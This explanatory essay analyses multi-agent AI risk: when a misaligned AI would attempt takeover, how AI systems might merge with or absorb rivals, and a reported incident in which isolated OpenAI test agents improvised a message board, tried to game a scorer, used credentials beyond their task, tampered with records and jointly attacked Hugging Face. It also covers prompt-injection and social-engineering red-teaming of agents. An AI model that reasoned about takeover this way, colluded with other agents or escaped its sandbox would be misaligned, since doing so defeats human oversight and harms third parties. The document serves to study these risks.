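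A system that is too weak to take over today also has to consider how many rivals will appear while it waits. Suppose a system is the only AGI so far, and its chance of overpowering human institutions is 1% now and doubles every year. If it overpowers them, it must then fight every other AGI, and each AGI is equally likely to win. Its overall chance of taking over is therefore its chance of overpowering human institutions divided by the number of AGIs.

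If the number of AGIs grows by half each year, waiting at first improves the system's chance of success. After almost seven years, it would be certain to overpower people, and its overall chance would be nearly 7%. Beyond that point, waiting would only add competitors. If the number of AGIs triples each year, the system's best chance is the 1% it has now. A slowly improving system may therefore have more reason to attack early than a quickly improving one, even though the attack would probably fail.

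On this view, a takeover that needed years of preparation would become a contest among many AI systems, and we would probably see failed attacks and sabotage before any system succeeded. Systems might also expose one another's plans to people to weaken a competitor. Even an updated version of the same system could be a rival if its developers had changed its goals. This assumes the systems want total control and calculate their chances well. A system with modest goals could continue its work, and if building an AGI required enormous resources, there might be few rivals.

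### Are several systems safer for people?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a multipolar outcome, partly because of a thought experiment in which each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is on people's side, whereas if many systems survive, about 10% of them will be. They expect people to do better with some powerful allies than with a 10% chance that the only dominant system is an ally, and think that people could also gain influence by joining alliances, as small states do. Millidge makes the related argument that an outcome with a single dominant agent requires perfect alignment on the first attempt.

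Having many systems changes how widely the aligned share can vary but not its average, which is 10% either way. Whether having many systems helps people depends on how many aligned ones it takes to protect them and on whether each system's alignment is independent of the others'. The table gives the probability that enough of 20 equally strong systems are aligned, assuming that copies of a model are either all aligned or all misaligned.

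| Aligned systems needed | 20 independent systems | 4 independent models, 5 copies of each | 20 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 34% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 34% | 10% |
| 10 | less than 0.001% | 5% | 10% |

Twenty independent systems are far safer than one if people need only one aligned system, but a single system is much safer if they need half of the systems to be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that people need a "critical mass" of aligned systems, but their preference depends on how large that is. A few aligned systems might be enough where defence is easy, but they might not last long where attackers have the advantage.

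Copies of one model give people little of the diversification that the thought experiment relies on. Anthropic found that copies often make the same choice even when they have many alternatives, as when 18 of 30 agents gave a branch the same name. In another experiment, it asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, a program that draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. In a writing workshop, several agents each called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though no one had suggested a subject.

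These experiments don't measure alignment. Agents that pick the same title can still respond differently to an opportunity to seize power, especially if their instructions differ. Deployed agents will probably also vary more than the ones tested. But the results make it risky to treat every running copy as a separate 10% chance. Twenty agents from four developers may be closer to four independent chances than to twenty, and fewer still if the developers all use similar training methods.

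Similarity also makes a group easier to defeat. An attacker that finds a security flaw in one copy can probably use it against the rest, so extra copies add much less protection than extra designs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest making AGIs more varied for this reason, though they acknowledge that developers may then be unable to align them all with the same method. Similarly, increasing the number of AGI projects shortens the lags between them but makes it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems at all.

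Several surviving systems could also fight a long war, with people as the civilian casualties. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such wars were likely enough, gambling once on a single system might be safer. They don't estimate that likelihood, which nobody knows, so their preference for a multipolar outcome is a judgement call.

*Agreements Have a Clock* gives another reason to doubt that keeping rivals close together is safer. In its model, the leader might pause development to reduce risk, and it can pause for longer if the follower needs more time to catch up. Halving diffusion to the follower adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time and lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by 11.2 percentage points, 6.9 of them because the leader can pause for longer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would rather shorten the lead, because a hostile leader could use the extra months to attack.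 The recommendations conflict partly because they concern different leaders. A longer lead is useful while careful people control the leading system and would use the time to make it safer, but it is dangerous once that system is pursuing its own goals.

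## How one AI system could absorb or direct another

An AI system that destroys a rival loses whatever the rival could have done for it, so it may prefer to keep the rival's hardware, data and skills and use them for a different purpose. If the rival agrees to merge, the two can build a successor that pursues some of each system's goals. If the stronger system seizes what the rival has, the rival's goals may have no further influence. The stronger system can also leave the rival running and delegate work to it, in which case the rival may keep its own goals while working toward the stronger system's.

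### Merging into a successor

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trading means haggling, enforcing contracts and missing good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the new company has to keep its managers and staff working for its owners rather than for themselves. In a mailing-list message titled *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) argued that AI systems could merge without this difficulty by building a third AI that wanted exactly what they had agreed on, then handing it all their information and property. Dai thought any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton this way.

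The third AI would maximise a weighted average of the two systems' utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher the more a system prefers that outcome. If the two functions are U_A and U_B, the successor picks the action with the highest expected value of

w_A U_A + w_B U_B,

where the weights w_A and w_B add up to 1. There is a good reason for this form. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. The economist John Harsanyi showed that when the parties agree on how likely each outcome is, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a sum like this one, with fixed weights.

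A system's weight in a merger can differ from its share of the outcome. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that can give a cake to Alice, give it to Bob, or split it evenly. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, and the robot maximizes the weighted sum of these values, with weights that add up to 1. Splitting the cake always scores 20, while giving it all to Alice scores 30 times her weight. The robot therefore splits the cake as long as both weights are above 1/3. If Bob's weight is 0.3, giving everything to Alice scores 21, so Bob gets nothing. A weaker system could likewise enter a merger with 30% of the weight and get none of what it wanted.

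Bargaining power comes from what each party could get without a deal. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, value a data centre as Alice and Bob value the cake. A would win a fight over it 80% of the time, and fighting would reduce each one's payoff by 2. A can expect 0.8 × 30 − 2 = 22 from a fight, and B can expect 4. A would therefore rather fight than accept half, which is worth 20 to it, and B would rather fight than accept nothing.

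They could still agree on a successor that tosses a coin, giving A the whole data centre on heads and half of it on tails. A would expect 25 and B would expect 10. This deal fits weights of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, which give both results a score of 20, so the successor has no reason to ignore the coin. If A's weight were slightly higher, the successor would always give A everything, and if it were slightly lower, the successor would always split the data centre.

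Utility also has no natural unit. If B doubled all its utilities, its preferences would stay the same, but at fixed weights they would count for twice as much in the sum. The parties therefore have to agree on a scale first, or bargain over outcomes and work out the weights afterwards.

### When the parties disagree about the world

Fixed weights stop working well if the parties have different beliefs. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from splitting it.

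A robot with fixed weights can't do this, because the colour doesn't change any of the scores it compares. Critch and Russell prove that any policy with fixed weights is worse than this bet for at least one of the two parties. Dai had suggested averaging the parties' beliefs as well as their utilities, but with equal weights the robot would then just cut the cake in half.

In the general result, the successor judges how well an action serves A using A's beliefs, and how well it serves B using B's. It also multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the successor has since observed.

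Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and an event happens to which A gave a probability of 0.8 and B gave 0.2. A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Only the ratio matters, so we can rescale these to 0.8 and 0.2. If a second event happens to which A and B gave the same probabilities as before, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06. A party that gave an event zero probability would permanently lose all its weight if the event happened.

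In their proof, Critch and Russell imagine a coin toss between the two parties, with the weights as the odds. The winner's beliefs describe the real world, and its utility function is the one that counts. They show that a policy is Pareto-optimal for the two parties if and only if, for some pair of weights, it would be the best policy for a single agent facing that toss. Such an agent would treat each observation as evidence about which world it was in and update the odds, which correspond to the shifting weights.

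Both parties can expect to gain from this. Suppose B gave the opposite event a probability of 0.8. Beforehand, A thinks it has an 80% chance of ending up with a weight of 0.8 and a 20% chance of ending up with 0.2, so it expects an average weight of 0.68. B expects the same for itself. They can't both be right, and a merger between equals may turn into absorption without anyone cheating. In the data centre example, a weight of 0.8 is enough for A to get everything, so B would lose its half after one bad prediction.

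The result makes the strong assumption that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own in response. A system that learns that a better-informed one disagrees with it should often reconsider instead of betting, which would remove some of the disagreement before the merger.

Critch and Russell were mainly thinking of people who share an AI system, such as two nations that might otherwise race to build one each. They point out that the parties must remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. If two AI systems have handed everything to a successor, the loser no longer has the means to break the contract. This makes the deal more stable, but it also gives a system that forecasts poorly a good reason not to sign.

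### Checking the successor

Dai argued that each system only has to check the successor while it is being built, which is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Both systems can watch every step, so neither has to trust claims about what the other was already doing.

They still need to know that the design will produce the goals they agreed on. That amounts to solving the alignment problem, at least for the successor. Today's models have no explicit utility function that anyone could copy into a weighted sum, and developers can't guarantee what goals a newly trained model will have.

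This is harder when the parties are unequal. If A is much more capable than B, A might hide a flaw in the successor that B can't find, and B would also be the one more at risk from a dishonest merger.

Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves. A whole group of them could adopt one combined utility function, and a trusted third party could check that everyone had made the change. This process might stop just short of a singleton, because once only two groups remain, no third party is left to check them.

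A system that insists on letting people correct it or switch it off could be unable to merge with a partner that won't accept human control. The two can't average their positions on this, because people either can switch off the merged system or they can't.

### Two fictional mergers

AI 2027, a fictional scenario about an AI race between the United States and China, describes a merger between two AI systems. The American system, Agent-5, and the Chinese one, DeepCent-2, have different goals, which their developers didn't intend, but neither system wants to fight the other. In 2029 they propose that a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replace them both. Consensus-1 carries out a compromise between the two systems' goals, though the two governments believe it will want both countries to flourish. In 2030 it kills almost everyone.

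In the scenario, the two sides could make the exchange safely by replacing their old systems gradually while each monitors the other. If one side breaks the deal after replacing 30% of its systems, it has to fight that 30% as well as everything the other side has. If each side started with 100 units of strength, the side that broke the deal would have 70 units against 130. Either side could hide a data centre, but once the successor runs most of a country's hardware, it will use that hardware to help search for the hidden site.

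The protection is weaker at the start, especially if the sides are unequal. Suppose A has 150 units and B has 100. Until A has replaced a sixth of its systems, it would still have the stronger force if it broke the deal. B could reasonably insist that A replace its first 25 units before B replaces any. These calculations assume that the replacement units enforce the treaty, so they depend on the earlier check of the successor's design.

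In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later work of fiction by the AI Futures Project, three AI systems divide up outer space. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3, which serves the United States and its allies, gets the other 25%. Elara-3 and the United States would probably win a war, but Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths and prefers a certain small share to the risk of losing everything. A stronger system that cares about people may therefore have to accept worse terms, because its opponents can threaten something it values.

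The three systems in this story also survive their agreement. They build a Consensus-1 to enforce it, but they keep their own goals and wait for their shares. Earlier in the story, Deep-2's predecessor and Agent-4 cooperate without building a successor. They mix their instances throughout one company's operations so that neither can seize power alone, which works only while they need each other.

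Fiction can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not that it's likely. The later scenario went through two earlier endings, first one without Consensus-1 and then one in which Consensus-1 served many nations. Both had problems, and the scenario's author wasn't sure whether this revealed something about the world or a lack of imagination.

### Taking over by force

Systems merge on terms that reflect what each could take by force, so a system that can easily take everything has little reason to give its rival's goals any weight. The lockouts over the Python backend were a small, real example of seizure. A locked-out agent still had its instructions and its own virtual machine, but it could no longer pursue its goal for the backend.

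Some agents tried to exploit a rival's defences. One instance of Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog program would mistake it for the program the watchdog was guarding.

An attacker can also take over the rival by rewriting its instructions, which erases its former task entirely. None of the lockouts Anthropic describes involved such a takeover.

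However, an AI system is hard to seize completely if copies of it exist elsewhere. In the AI Futures Project's story, the American president forces one company to sell most of its computing power to a competitor, and the company has to shut down Agent-4. But copies of Agent-4 have already escaped, so its goals survive the loss of nearly all its original hardware. An agent can also gain some control over a rival without seizing anything, as the vending agent did when it threatened to cut off a competitor's supply.

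### Delegating to other agents

Most AI systems that direct others today were designed to do so. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. *SearchSwarm* (2026) presents delegation as a way around this limit for research tasks too long for one window. The main agent gives parts of a task to separate instances, and each returns only a condensed result.

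Some developers train agents to direct other agents. In Agent Swarm, a system from the team behind the Kimi models, reinforcement learning improves how the main agent allocates tasks, but the subagents' weights stay frozen, so they learn nothing about dealing with the main agent. Such a hierarchy has little to absorb, because a subagent created for one task has no earlier goal to give up and usually stops after reporting back.

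Delegation becomes more like a relationship when the second agent already works for someone else. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task. An agent that accepts a task may then withhold information or put other aims first, which economists call the principal-agent problem. They think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expect this to change once agents act for many different users, companies and other agents. The weaker agent then keeps its own goals, and the agent directing it has to watch for them.

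Agents that obey too readily cause the opposite problem. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, each may pass on a small misunderstanding because nothing in the request looks forbidden. If, for example, each handover preserved the original intention 95% of the time, five handovers would preserve it only about 77% of the time. A subordinate may also hesitate to question a more capable agent, as junior pilots have sometimes hesitated to correct a captain.

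Permissions limit how much power one agent can pass to another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes a system in which an agent may use delegated authority only under stated conditions, such as within the European Union. Software checks the whole chain of delegation whenever an agent tries to act. The paper concentrates on access to resources because restricting what an agent can reach is easier than restricting everything it might do. An agent directing others under such a system couldn't gain lasting control just by giving orders, because its authority would end when the conditions no longer held.

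### What a chief agent adds

If agents were much more productive when another agent directed them, developers would have a strong reason to build hierarchies, and a capable agent would have a reason to seek subordinates. Anthropic's experiments offer mixed evidence on whether they are.

Anthropic gave the same prompt to a swarm of 45 AI agents searching for security flaws, with no agent in charge. A separate arbiter agent decided only whether each finding was new and valid. Anthropic directed the agents working alone more closely by telling them where to look, but they found 21 flaws, compared with the swarm's 266. The swarm also found more flaws per million tokens (the small units of text that models process), about 10 compared with about 3.

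About half the swarm's findings came from code outside the directories assigned to the solitary agents. Without those findings, the swarm's rate falls to about 5 per million, not far from the solitary agents' rate, so the freedom to choose where to search explains much of the swarm's advantage.

Assigning places to search still had some value, because the solitary agents found 9 flaws that the much larger swarm missed. Another 12 turned up in both searches.

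The game-building trials tested the effect of having a chief more directly. Anthropic compared the prompt that appointed a CEO with one that assigned teams such as core programming, art direction and play-testing, and with one that told the agents to form teams. The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games ran too fast for people and had confusing interfaces.

The choice of model mattered more. With 80 agents, swarms running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 managed to share files extensively and still get its changes accepted. (Anthropic averaged these measures over the three prompts, so a small benefit from having a CEO could be hidden in them.)

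It isn't surprising that the CEO added so little, since it ran on the same model as its workers and so had no better taste in games. Anthropic also doesn't mention any special power to approve or reject their work. Delegating a task may also save an agent less work than it saves a human manager. Anthropic observes that for agents, passing on context takes about as much work as acting on it. Tomašev and colleagues similarly conclude that some tasks are too small to be worth delegating, because negotiating and checking the work would take more work than doing it.

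An agent that directs others also depends on what they report. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent used reports from four scripted scouts to make decisions such as choosing a route. One scout sometimes lied, but the reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch it. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A directing agent that receives only condensed results would have fewer contradictions to notice.

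Putting all the information in one place produced a much clearer gain. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that revealed the right one were split among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time. But a real chief would have to get those facts from subordinates who might not realise which ones mattered, or might have reasons to withhold them.

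## How agents recruit, direct and protect other agents

The CEO agents in Anthropic's game-building trials were appointed by a prompt and made little difference. In July 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI began directing others without anyone appointing it. It was one of about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over a message board they improvised, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

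In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how the group worked. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote before acting.

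### How isolated agents found one another

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks.

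Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but they all downloaded software from the same internal service. Some of the agents that were stuck searched this service for a way to cheat and noticed traces of other agents. One, which named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, realised it could leave short notes there. It posted a request for help on the evening of 8 July, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

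PHASEONE10841 started the main board, but the agents would probably have found each other without it. About five hours earlier, other agents had set up a different board that PHASEONE10841 didn't know about. Agents had also exchanged messages through the same service in June, but OpenAI wiped those messages when it replaced the service on 6 July. Testing resumed the next day, and new agents were communicating again within 24 hours. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been improvising boards since at least May.

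### A shared problem and a shared mistake

The agents had different tasks, but all had to pass the same automated scorer. Within hours they worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They didn't think they could use this method, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. The group called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its answer in the wrong way, and such an agent had little hope of passing.

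As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer that didn't exist in the form they imagined. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, as the agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records stored there.

The group was good at correcting some mistakes. When one agent suggested how to generate the answers, another tested the method against a real answer from its own task. But the agents had a much harder time discovering that the scorer was less strict than they thought, because an agent shut down after submitting and couldn't report that it had passed.

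This mistake gave agents with different tasks a reason to work together. A fact about the scorer is just as useful to each agent no matter how many learn it, and sharing it takes almost no effort. By contrast, when one agent succeeds on a crowded server, it leaves less room for the others.

### How one agent became a coordinator

About ten hours after the main board started, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841. The second agent had a much larger budget, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and decided that the new agent could "take over research". The second agent reasoned that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything". It then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of their work. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to the second agent. With so small a sample,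 the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

The coordinator lasted longer than most of the other agents and had its predecessor's notes and an overview of the work, but it had no special permissions over the others. It sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July, but only about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were organising the attack on Hugging Face. Full subordination requires lasting power, which the coordinator didn't have. Still, it achieved something that the appointed CEOs apparently didn't, perhaps because the agents on the board all wanted to solve the same problem and many were already working on it when the assignments arrived.

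The hierarchy was also short-lived. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because of something outside their control. By early that morning, all 11 agents that the investigation identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone, and activity on the board had fallen sharply.

### Holds, vetoes and signatures

The agents developed rules for sharing files and tools. An agent could be the "owner" of a file, ask the others for a "hold" on changes, or "veto" a plan. In one case, a file owned by agent B disappeared and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy but was reluctant to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. D looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and posted its copy when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D.

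Other agents followed these rules in form but with little effect. One announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold, and suspected the culprit was reckless or malicious.

Anyone could post on the board under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action. The agents then began to use cryptographic signatures, which show that two messages come from the same sender. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and the group had sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. A later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice.

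### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or make its own task impossible. The coordinator assigned long-running agents as recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer for these experiments.

An agent that expects to fail its own task needs little altruism to volunteer for a risky experiment that could help others. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and the experiment would end that chance. The experiment has a 10% chance of producing information that would raise 300 other agents' chances of passing by 5 percentage points each. The others would gain an expected 0.1 × 300 × 0.05 = 1.5 passes, and the volunteer would lose an expected 0.02. The agent should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 1/75 of its own. If its own chance of passing were 60%, it would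 have to value another's pass at more than two-fifths of its own.

Some of the agents reasoned roughly this way. One had a very large budget left and worried about throwing away its chance, but it was already "poisoned" and other agents urged it to go ahead. It concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This calculation was probably wrong, because the mistake about the scorer kept the agent from knowing that it had a good chance of passing.

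Other agents needed more pressure. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had no score to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A had earlier reasoned, "We should obey collective", and it seems to have gone through with the experiment, although Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm this.

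Agents could also refuse. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared to run it, decided that the danger to its own task outweighed the small benefit, and cancelled it minutes before submitting. There is no sign that the group punished the agent.

### Joining the attack

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. They generally knew this was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

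That percentage describes a selected group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 participated on the board, most of them after getting stuck and looking for a way to cheat. An agent with a solvable task might have responded differently to the same invitation.

One agent worked out that another had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, judged this to be malicious activity and decided to stay away. A second agent chose on ethical grounds not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but it kept using credentials it had no right to use.

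Agents sometimes used the board to restrain one another too. One agent had gained access to an email account and asked the others whether it could write to a researcher to request some data. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving access. The first agent obeyed and did not send the email, out of the same deference to the group that had drawn agents into the attack.

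No agent tried to warn a human, so even the one that stayed out of the attack did nothing to stop it. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered warning anyone. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it and didn't look for one.

### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated, so the investigators couldn't question it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

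There was also far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators worry that this analysis may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The records weren't complete or fully reliable either, since some agents had tampered with their own. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of what the agents were trying to do.

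### Why the agents went along

A common interest is the simplest explanation for why agents joined the attack. The investigation looked at 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour and recorded every reason each seemed to have. Of these agents, 97 seemed to want information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 seemed to want to find solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 seemed to join because they had a direct assignment or a place in the division of labour, and 21 because they wanted to help their peers or the group. An AI model sorted the reasons and nobody checked its work carefully, but the gap between the first two reasons and the last two is large.

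A common interest doesn't explain everything. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. Some agents also gave up what they believed was a chance of passing.

Training may partly explain this. One researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An agent that has learned to carry out assignments from a legitimate coordinator may treat an assignment on an unauthorised board the same way. This would fit the agents that took up a role in the attack with hardly any deliberation, but it fits less well with those that delayed, vetoed plans or withdrew. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation is a plausible guess for now.

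A third explanation is that language models tend to do what they are asked, whoever asks. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes many examples from February 2026, when twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and access to a chat server. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. After one agent published some researchers' names without consent, a researcher kept rejecting its proposed remedies as insufficient until it agreed to leave the server. The recruiters' pressure on KAM1196A worked in a similar way.

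But these agents were responding to people, usually one at a time. On the message board, hundreds of other agents were already doing what the newcomer was being asked to do, which may have made the activity look normal. The three explanations also reinforce one another, because an agreeable agent trained in teamwork has little reason to question an assignment that seems to serve its own goal.

Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the conditions. If agents with easy tasks still took assignments from strangers, a common interest would matter less than it seems to. If they accepted assignments from other agents but not from unknown people, training in teamwork would explain this better than general agreeableness. Researchers could reasonably start with GPT-5.6 Sol, because it took part in the incident and is publicly available.

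### Help left behind for later agents

Later that month, a different developer's model behaved similarly while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created, and later agents found and used them.

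AISI doesn't name the model that left the offers, but it was probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

These agents had no live discussion, no coordinator and no crowd to follow. An agent can use an account it finds without deferring to the agent that made it, so the case is weaker evidence of deference than the message board. It does show that agents can cooperate without running at the same time, as long as they can write somewhere that later agents will look. Mythos 5 is not an OpenAI model, so a peculiarity of OpenAI's training can't easily explain both cases.

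The agents on the board had impossible tasks, and in several of AISI's runs a faulty prompt similarly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its instructions. But in some runs agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it doesn't yet know to what extent the agents thought the situation was fictional.

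In the same incident, an agent tried to recruit other AI systems in a more hostile way, by planting instructions where it thought they might read and carry them out. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. An agent recruited this way doesn't need to share the recruiter's goal or even know that it has been recruited.

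### Believing other agents

Agents that cooperate also have to decide whether to believe one another. In Anthropic's test with the lying scout, nobody warned the deciding agent that a report might be false. Anthropic compared each model's decisions with two simple rules. The first was to trust every report, and the second was to ignore a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second rule.

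Anthropic thinks models are gullible because most of their work rewards them for following instructions and gives them little experience of people who want to exploit them. The test measures a fairly narrow skill, since the scouts followed a script and couldn't argue, flatter or ask for favours. A model that can spot an inconsistent report may still give in to a persistent recruiter.

Making agents more suspicious would also make another kind of failure worse. When Anthropic divided information among a group of agents, the group often failed because the one agent with a decisive fact didn't share it or couldn't persuade the rest. People use reputations, courts and reviewers to help them trust selectively, but agents have few equivalents. The signatures on the message board were a small step in this direction, although a signature proves only who sent a claim, not whether it is true.

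Agents can mislead one another through honest mistakes as well as lies. The OpenAI agents ran on virtual machines that sometimes restarted in waves. After two large waves, one agent predicted when the next would come and persuaded others to hurry their experiments, but no wave came at that time. A different agent had made a prediction earlier, and others had quickly debunked it.

### How behaviour spreads

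If many agents start doing the same thing, they may have copied one another or had the same idea independently. Independent invention is quite likely among copies of one model. On OpenAI's message board, one agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but no one ever used it. About five hours later, another agent also came up with the idea of mailboxes, apparently without having seen the first one. The first clear case of copying that the investigation found came several hours after that, when an agent inspected another agent's mailbox and set up one like it. Counting mailboxes alone would have overestimated how much the agents were learning from each other.

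Shapira and colleagues observed agents teaching each other directly. An agent called Doug explained to another, Mira, how to download research papers. Doug's first method failed because Mira's computer was set up differently and the website blocked it, but another link Doug suggested worked. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so Doug passed on experience that Mira lacked rather than a new ability.

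Agents can pass on bad practices in the same way. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server, and Ash stored a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to act in particular ways. Ash refused about half of these instructions at first, but the researcher kept rewording them until it complied. Ash removed people from the server and sent another agent, Flux, manipulative emails intended to make Flux shut down.

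Ash also shared the constitution with other agents and explained it to them, though neither the researcher nor the document had told it to. This gave the researcher a way to reach agents he or she had never spoken to. It shows how an instruction could spread, but not how far it would get, because an agent can receive rules without obeying them.

In another test, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and described an invented emergency involving a dangerous person. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list, and within minutes worried recipients were asking about it. A researcher also tried to make an agent publish a disguised message telling every agent that read it to send out its details and spread a false warning. That agent decoded the message and refused, and it resisted more than 14 variations on a related trick. An accusation that seems to come from a trusted owner apparently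 spreads more easily than an obvious attack, as it does among people.

Agents can also make one another more cautious. Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while Mira agreed to the same request. When the two discussed it, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like social engineering, and Mira said that it would refuse next time. But Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have retained it after the conversation ended.

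Agreement between agents can also make them too confident. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor controlled the owner's chat account. Both correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by messaging the account that might have been stolen. They then took each other's agreement as confirmation, though both were relying on the same faulty check.

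The researchers chose these individual cases because they were interesting, and didn't try to measure how often such cases occur. The cases show that advice, rules and rumours can pass between agents without a person forwarding them, but not whether an idea would die out after two or three agents or reach thousands.

### Do agents favour other AI systems?

The OpenAI agents often wrote of their "peers" and the "collective", which sounds like loyalty. An agent that lies for other AI systems, protects them from being shut down, or prefers them to people may be loyal to them. Helping another agent with a shared project is much weaker evidence of loyalty, because the helper may only want the project to succeed.

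The group on the message board did little to keep its members running. Recruiters asked agents to risk what one message called "permadeath", and chose those with little time left because their loss would matter least. When several volunteers in one experiment suddenly went silent, another agent warned the rest to stop. The warning may have saved some of them, but it also preserved agents that were useful to the group. An agent that wanted other AI systems to survive for their own sake would have had reason to object to the experiments from the start.

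The agents didn't report one another to humans. The few that considered it decided against it because they thought it wasn't their task or that they had nobody to tell, rather than out of loyalty.

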